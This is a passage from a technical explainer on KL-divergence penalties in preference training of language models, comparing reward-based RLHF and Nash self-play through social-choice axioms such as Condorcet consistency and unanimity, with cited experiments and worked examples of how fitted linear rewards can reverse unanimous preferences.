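| One of n ballots changes the policy by at most 1/(nτ) | strong convexity, which reverse KL and chi-squared have |
| A Condorcet winner gains on the reference | holds for all three penalties above |
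| Exact duplicates that share one reference weight change nothing else | any f-divergence |
| Against a fixed opponent, the odds of a against b ignore other responses | reverse KL |
| The reference's ballot is τ · log(π_ref(a)/π_ref(b)) | reverse KL |

*Strong convexity* means that the penalty curves upwards by at least a fixed amount everywhere. Forward KL doesn't satisfy it. At τ = 0.1, if the reference almost never gives a and a's share of the vote is just above 60%, changing one ballot can move the policy by nearly twice the 1/(nτ) bound.

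Lee and colleagues show that strong convexity also speeds up learning. When developers estimate P from data, the resulting policy's shortfall in the regularized game grows only with the square of the estimation error. Earlier proofs of such fast rates relied on KL's exponential formula.

### Self-play with different penalties

Tang, Yoon and colleagues (2025) write in *RSPO* that most self-play methods for preference training don't explicitly penalize leaving the original model. They added different penalties to the loss of one such method, SPPO, which approximates multiplicative weights. They trained Mistral-7B-Instruct for three rounds on about 60,000 prompts, with a small model called PairRM judging pairs of responses. The table gives results on the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark after the third round. The win rate corrects for response length, and a lower Self-BLEU score means repeated answers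 to a prompt overlap less.

| Penalty | Win rate | Self-BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.5% | 0.758 |
| Chi-squared | 30.0% | 0.739 |
| Reverse KL | 34.2% | 0.691 |
| Forward and reverse KL | 35.4% | 0.714 |

More rounds without the penalty didn't close the gap, as the best of nine in Tang and colleagues' own replication reached 29.2%. Using the best penalty for each model also raised the win rate from 38.8% to 43.7% on an eight-billion-parameter Llama model and from 50.5% to 51.8% on a two-billion-parameter Gemma model.

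In the tabular setting, no policy beats the exact maximal lottery in a vote, so a penalty can't improve on it. Tang and colleagues offer the most likely explanation for the gain, which is that PairRM inaccurately scores responses unlike those it was trained on, and staying near the reference keeps the policy away from them. Part of the gain may come from tuning, because they tuned the strength of each penalty but ran SPPO with its default settings.

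The diversity scores fit the earlier point that the KL penalty favors randomness. The comparison here was with no penalty, and without one a policy can settle on one of several equally good responses. Reverse KL's reputation for narrowing a model's output applies to a different case, where it pulls a limited model towards a target with several peaks.

### Who has dropped the penalty?

Whether a published recipe keeps the KL term depends largely on what the model is learning. Training on human preferences still uses the textbook form of the penalty, as in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), except in unpenalized self-play and SimPO.

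The KL penalty has become optional in training on questions with checkable answers, such as mathematics problems, where a program supplies the reward and there are no votes to aggregate. Most methods for this training build on GRPO, an algorithm that samples a group of answers to each question and rewards those that score above the group's average. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-R1, an influential reasoning model from 2025, kept GRPO's KL penalty. *iGRPO* (2026), a later method for mathematics, also keeps it. DAPO, a widely used variant of GRPO, removes it, according to *BFS-PO* (2026).

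The reasons for removing the KL penalty vary. *Learning When to Think* (2026) sets the coefficient to zero because the penalty, though it stabilizes ordinary RLHF, would discourage behavior that the starting model rarely shows, such as stopping its reasoning early. *Aryabhata 2* (2026), which trains a model for science and mathematics questions, removes the penalty because the model being trained and the reference didn't both fit in the memory of two graphics processors.

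Removing the KL term can also make training fail. In *Target Policy Optimization* (2026), GRPO without the term collapsed when the reward came only at the end of a task. However, those models were trained from scratch, and the penalty measured distance from the policy that had just generated the data. The result is evidence that a KL term can stabilize optimization, but it is not relevant to whether an original model should influence the outcome.

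### The starting model's weight without a penalty

Training without a penalty still begins somewhere. In the tabular setting, a step of *natural gradient* ascent, a policy-gradient method that measures the size of a step by how much the probabilities change, multiplies each probability by an exponential:

π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_t(y) · e^{s · u_t(y)}

Here s is the step size and u_t(y) is the reward of y at step t, or its votes against π_t in self-play. After T steps,

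log π_T(y) = log π_0(y) + s · Σ_{t=0}^{T−1} u_t(y) + constant

With fixed rewards, the policy after T steps of size s is exactly the KL-penalized optimum for the reference π_0 and τ = 1/(sT). For example, a hundred steps of size 0.1 give the starting model the same weight as a penalty with τ = 0.1. This weight keeps shrinking as long as training continues, whereas a fixed penalty would hold it constant.

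Ordinary gradient steps on the same tabular policy give the starting model even more weight at first, because a response's score changes in proportion to its current probability. If one of two responses has a probability of 1%, its log-odds grow about fifty times more slowly than under the natural gradient.

Checkable answers have a reward of 1 if correct and 0 if not. The formula then multiplies the probabilities of all correct answers by the same factor, so as the penalty approaches zero, only correct answers remain, in their initial proportions. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) proves more generally that, under suitable conditions, policy-gradient training with such a reward ends at the always-correct policy closest to the starting model in KL divergence. The starting model then determines which correct answers the trained model gives, but not whether it answers correctly.

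Experiments by Shenfeld and colleagues support a milder form of this. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B on mathematics, science questions and tool use, by GRPO without a KL penalty or by imitating example answers. At equal accuracy on the new task, the GRPO models kept more of their earlier abilities, and on the science questions they had also moved less from the starting model in KL divergence. To find the cause, the researchers compared four methods on those questions. The two that learned from the model's own samples stayed closer to the starting model than the two that learned from a fixed dataset, whether or not the method also used wrong answers. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) likewise attributes reinforcement learning's lower forgetting to training on the model's own samples, not to the KL term.

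SimPO was one of the two methods that moved far. Dropping the reference may therefore reduce the starting model's influence much more in preference training on a fixed dataset than in training on the model's own samples. But Shenfeld and colleagues used correct and incorrect answers in that test, so it doesn't measure what happens when people disagree.

Sampling from the current model also doesn't keep training safe indefinitely. SPPO trained the model on its own responses in every round, but Tang and colleagues still saw its win rate decline in later rounds. The version with a reverse KL penalty held up better.

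## How far do trained models follow the theory?

A real reward model turns a prompt and a response into a long list of numbers, called *features*, and computes the reward from them with weights shared across all prompts and responses. It therefore can't set each response's reward independently, which the tabular setting assumes is possible. Changing the weights to fit one comparison better also changes the rewards of other responses. Most of the responses the model scores never appeared in a comparison, so their rewards depend on what it learned from those that did.

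In the tabular setting, reward-based training always gives the larger boost to a response that everyone prefers. With shared weights, even this guarantee fails.

### How a fitted reward can reverse a unanimous vote

*Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* studies the simplest case, in which the reward is a weighted sum of features. Each voter also ranks responses by some weighted sum, so the model could reproduce any single voter's ranking. Developers fit the weights by minimizing a loss that grows with the reward gap whenever the gap contradicts a vote. The paper proves that for every standard convex loss, including the Bradley-Terry loss, there are electorates in which everyone prefers one response to another but the fitted reward ranks it lower. This can happen even when every voter has ranked every response.

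The original proof uses six responses and gives a wrong set of weights for one group of voters, though the error is easy to correct. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) reduced the number of responses to four in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*. The example below follows their layout with rounder numbers. Suppose answers to the question about lending to a brother differ only in warmth and brevity. Two thirds of people care only about warmth, and the other third only about brevity.

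| Response | Warmth | Brevity |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0 | 0 |
| Polished | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Warm | 3 | −4 |
| Gushing | 4 | −6 |

Everyone prefers the polished answer to the plain one. The two groups disagree about every other pair, and the warmer answer gets two thirds of the votes.

First ignore the tiny difference between plain and polished. With free rewards, the Bradley-Terry fit would then give 0 to both, 0.52 to warm and 0.88 to gushing. A linear reward with weight θ₁ on warmth and θ₂ on brevity can match these values if

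3θ₁ − 4θ₂ = 0.52 and 4θ₁ − 6θ₂ = 0.88

The only solution is about θ₁ = −0.19 and θ₂ = −0.27. The best-fitting reward therefore falls with both warmth and brevity, although nobody wants less of either. In the large, disputed comparisons, one quality always rises as the other falls, so these comparisons don't show that both are good. Only the comparison between plain and polished shows this, and ranking that pair wrongly adds almost nothing to the loss.

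Putting the small difference back and refitting gives weights of −0.07 and −0.19. Both are still negative, so the polished answer gets the lower reward. The gap is only 0.003, too small to matter for these two answers, but the model also scores answers that nobody compared. Everyone would prefer a new answer with warmth 1 and brevity 1 to the plain one, yet its reward is 0.26 lower. Training cuts its odds relative to the plain answer 13-fold at τ = 0.1 but by less than a quarter at τ = 1, so a strong KL penalty limits the damage from this kind of error.

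The theorem doesn't cover Nash training, which uses P instead of rewards. But Nash training for a language model also needs a learned model of P, and that model has to generalize from the same sparse comparisons.

In the tabular setting, keeping only the majority's choice for each pair gives the Copeland rule, which respects unanimous votes. But with linear rewards, any rule that uses only the direction of each majority can reverse a unanimous vote. Sometimes no linear reward reproduces all the majority preferences, so the rule has to contradict at least one, and the majority labels don't show which were unanimous.

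*Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* proposes as a remedy a rule that builds a ranking from the top down. At each position, the rule chooses the response with the most majority wins among those that some linear reward could still place there, considering only rankings that respect every unanimous preference. The rule also satisfies majority consistency. But it determines only the order of the rewards, and with a KL penalty their size matters too, since doubling every reward has the same effect as halving τ. A developer using the rule would still have to decide how much weight to give the votes relative to the reference policy.

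### Do larger models or better data help?

Hollender and Kraiczy attribute the reversal to a limit on the size of the weights. When people disagree about a comparison, a large reward gap in either direction contradicts many votes, so disputed comparisons keep the weights small. Within that limit, the weights are fitted mostly to comparisons that are frequent or that involve large differences in features.

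They show that a limit on the weights can cause the problem even without disagreement. With one voter, three responses and weights of fixed total length, the best fit can contradict the voter's preferences. The regularization and early stopping that keep real reward models from reaching infinite rewards could therefore also cause some reversals.

Unanimity can also fail for more flexible models. Hollender and Kraiczy prove this for polynomial rewards of any fixed degree and for neural networks with one hidden layer and bounded weights. Three voters are enough in both cases, but the constructions use more responses for larger models. For polynomials of degree k, they use k(k + 1) + 2 responses, which is 4 for a linear reward and 112 for degree 10. Hollender and Kraiczy conjecture that the result extends to deeper networks and to transformers, the architecture of today's language models. These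 theorems don't establish how common such failures are.

Changing the data works better. Each comparison has a direction in feature space, from one response to the other, and a length. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that if the comparisons cover all directions evenly and have equal lengths, a fitted linear reward respects every unanimous preference, including those about pairs that nobody compared. (At least two voters must have different weights.)

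The proof relies on symmetry. When the data are this even, each voter's loss for reward weights of a given length depends only on the angle between those weights and the voter's own, and a smaller angle means a smaller loss. Suppose the fitted weights opposed a change that all voters like. Turning the weights towards that change, without altering their length, would reduce their angle to every voter's weights. Every voter's loss would fall, so the original weights can't have been the best fit.

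A developer can easily make the feature differences equal in length by rescaling them before computing the loss. In the example with four answers, this rescaling alone gives the polished answer the higher reward. Covering all directions is harder and may require reweighting the comparisons or collecting new ones. It may also conflict with the advice from the work on distortion to compare the reference model's own responses, since those may vary in only a few ways.

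Even with ideal data, majority preferences can still lose. Hollender and Kraiczy doubt that this is a defect. If 51% of people share one set of weights and the other 49% share another, following every majority would mean adopting the first set entirely, when a compromise might be better.

### How often do fitted rewards break the axioms?

In *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026) measured violations on real votes from the Habermas Machine, an AI system that drafts statements for groups discussing political questions. For each question, five people ranked four statements. Each sample had 500 questions and therefore 2,000 statements, each represented by 768 features from a fixed text encoder.

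They compared the linear Bradley-Terry fit with their own method, which penalizes a linear reward for each unanimous or majority preference it fails to reproduce.

| Preferences that the linear reward reverses | Bradley-Terry fit | Nasipuri and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimous | 2.2% | 0.4% |
| Other majorities | 22.7% | 1.7% |
| All | 17.5% | 1.4% |

Only the first row isolates the effect of shared weights, because free rewards never reverse a unanimous preference. Free rewards do reverse some majorities, as Borda's method does with the five voters, so the second row combines those reversals with the effect of shared weights. The test also favors the new method, because the researchers scored it on the same preferences they had fitted it to, so the figures don't show which reward would rank new statements better.

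Nasipuri and colleagues also ask when a linear reward can satisfy the axioms, after dropping some majority preferences to break cycles. A suitable reward always exists if the number of responses is at most one more than the number of features and the features are in general position, meaning they have no special alignment. With 2,000 statements and 768 features, a suitable reward is not guaranteed.

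The paper measures the shortfall by computing the smallest corrections to individual rewards that would make the axioms hold. The corrections added up to about 0.002 on average, so in at least some samples, no linear reward with weights between −1 and 1 met all the requirements by the chosen margin of 0.00001. A smaller margin might have been achievable. The paper's violation rates measure how often fitted rewards break the axioms, not how often a linear reward could satisfy them all.

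Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) argue in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* that giving a reward model more features can reduce one part of its avoidable loss while increasing another. The first part comes from features too coarse to distinguish responses that people judge differently. The second comes from preferences that no single set of rewards can fit, such as cycles, and it can grow as finer features reveal more of these conflicts. In tests on synthetic preferences, joke ratings and sushi rankings, the first part fell and the second rose as they added features, and the total was often lowest with an intermediate number of features.

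The intermediate optimum probably reflects limited data, incomplete fitting or the bound that Dong and colleagues place on the rewards. A reward with finer features can always match one with coarser features, so with exact fitting its total loss can't be higher. Adding features still brings a model closer to the tabular setting, where the fit settles the remaining conflicts by Borda's method.

### When each pair has one labeler

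Xiao and colleagues attribute RLHF's success to the practice of having one labeler per pair, which makes ordinary fitting follow the Copeland rule. Their theorem assumes that each response's reward can be set freely and that every pair of responses has exactly one label. It allows different people to label different pairs, and it allows the labels to form cycles.

Under these conditions, reward-based training satisfies Condorcet consistency and its extension to whole rankings, so if the labels form a complete ranking, the rewards reproduce it. Unanimity can still fail. If three labels form a cycle, the three responses get equal rewards, even though the only vote on each pair favored one response over the other.

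How well the recorded labels reflect the population's majorities depends on how comparisons are assigned to labelers. Xiao and colleagues cite an OpenAI project in which labelers ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt, which gives 6 to 36 comparisons. If one person ranks the whole list, the recorded Condorcet winner is that person's favorite. Training on that prompt alone, with free rewards, would then be a random dictatorship. Among the five voters, the Condorcet winner a would win 60% of the time, compared with 36% when a different random voter labels each pair.

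The assumption that every pair has a label also rules out sparse data, where most responses are compared with only a few others. Xiao and colleagues call RLHF's agreement with the majority axioms "largely incidental", since it results from the cost of hiring a second labeler. They recommend majority labels for developers who collect several labels per pair. These labels guarantee unanimity with free rewards but not with linear ones.

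### Three colors and no penalty

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* tests the predicted rules in color experiments on Gemma 2 2B, a two-billion-parameter model without instruction training. For each electorate, the researchers drew 2,048 comparisons and trained one copy of the model with RLHF and another with SPO, a self-play method designed to produce the maximal lottery. They set the KL coefficient to zero for both.

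| Electorate | RLHF | Self-play |
|---|---|---|
| The five voters, three colors | the Borda winner, almost always | the Condorcet winner, almost always |
| The same voters without the third color | the majority's favorite | the majority's favorite |
| Three equal groups in a cycle | one color, always | each color about a third of the time |

The first row is strong evidence for the predicted difference because, with about 680 comparisons per pair, the Borda winner's lead over the Condorcet winner is nearly five times its standard error.

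In the cycle, the three colors have equal Borda scores in the population, so RLHF's choice of one color reflects random variation in the sample and the training run. Sampling error alone would typically make two fitted rewards differ by about 0.06. Without a penalty, even a gap this small can lead the model to choose one color every time. At τ = 0.1, the same gap would multiply the odds of one color against another by only 1.8, so a KL penalty with a uniform reference would have kept all three colors in use.

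The self-play result for the cycle is less informative because the training procedure itself favored equal shares, which are the maximal lottery for this electorate. The procedure rewarded entropy to encourage exploration and drew a tenth of each batch uniformly from the three colors. An uneven cycle, such as that of the 23 voters, would be a better test, because a push towards equal shares would not produce its maximal lottery.

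Self-play was also easier here than it would be in practice, because the vote shares came directly from the dataset rather than from a learned model of P. The experiment shows that a language model can learn the rule when the preferences are known, but not that it can do so when it must generalize from sparse comparisons.

### Summaries of online posts

The 2023 summarization experiment with Nash-MD was closer to real use and kept the KL penalty. All the models started from the same supervised model, which was also their reference, and the settings for the Nash variants differed only in the opponent.

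With PaLM 2 as the judge, the variant that gave the reference policy a weight of 0.125 in the opponent's mixture won 60% of comparisons against RLHF and 59% against pure self-play.

The win over self-play could occur even if self-play reached the regularized equilibrium it aims for, because a rival further from the reference can win a majority against that equilibrium. To win 59%, the rival's divergence must exceed the equilibrium's by at least 0.09/τ, which is 0.9 at τ = 0.1. Win rates alone don't show whether the rival had moved that far or self-play had missed its equilibrium. The inequality also concerns win rates under the preference model used in training, and PaLM 2 may have judged differently. The experiment therefore shows that penalized Nash training can improve summaries, but it doesn't test which voting rule the training computes.

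### What would measure the reference's vote?

Neither experiment varied the reference model or τ. The color tests used a KL coefficient of zero, so the reference added nothing to the votes, and in the summarization test its contribution was fixed. These results can't confirm that the reference adds τ · log(π_ref(a)/π_ref(b)) to the votes, and they don't test the predicted switch from the Borda winner to the Condorcet winner as τ falls. The experiments on different penalties in the previous section changed the reference's influence, but they measured benchmark scores and diversity rather than how the model settled known disagreements.

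The experiment by Liu, Xu and colleagues with politically different copies of Llama comes closer, but it can't fully separate the influence of the starting point from that of the reference, because each copy was both in its own training.

A clearer test would train several copies of a model from the same starting weights, penalizing each for departing from a different reference. Under the theory, when there are two possible responses, doubling the reference odds of one should double its final odds at every τ, for both reward-based and Nash training. If the starting weights matter more than the penalty, changing the reference should have much less effect.

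The color task would suit this test because each answer is a single word, so differences in phrasing and length would not distort the reference's probabilities. With the five voters and τ = 0.1, replacing a uniform reference with one that gives the Borda winner 80% probability should cut the Condorcet winner's share under Nash training from 64% to 25%, as calculated earlier.
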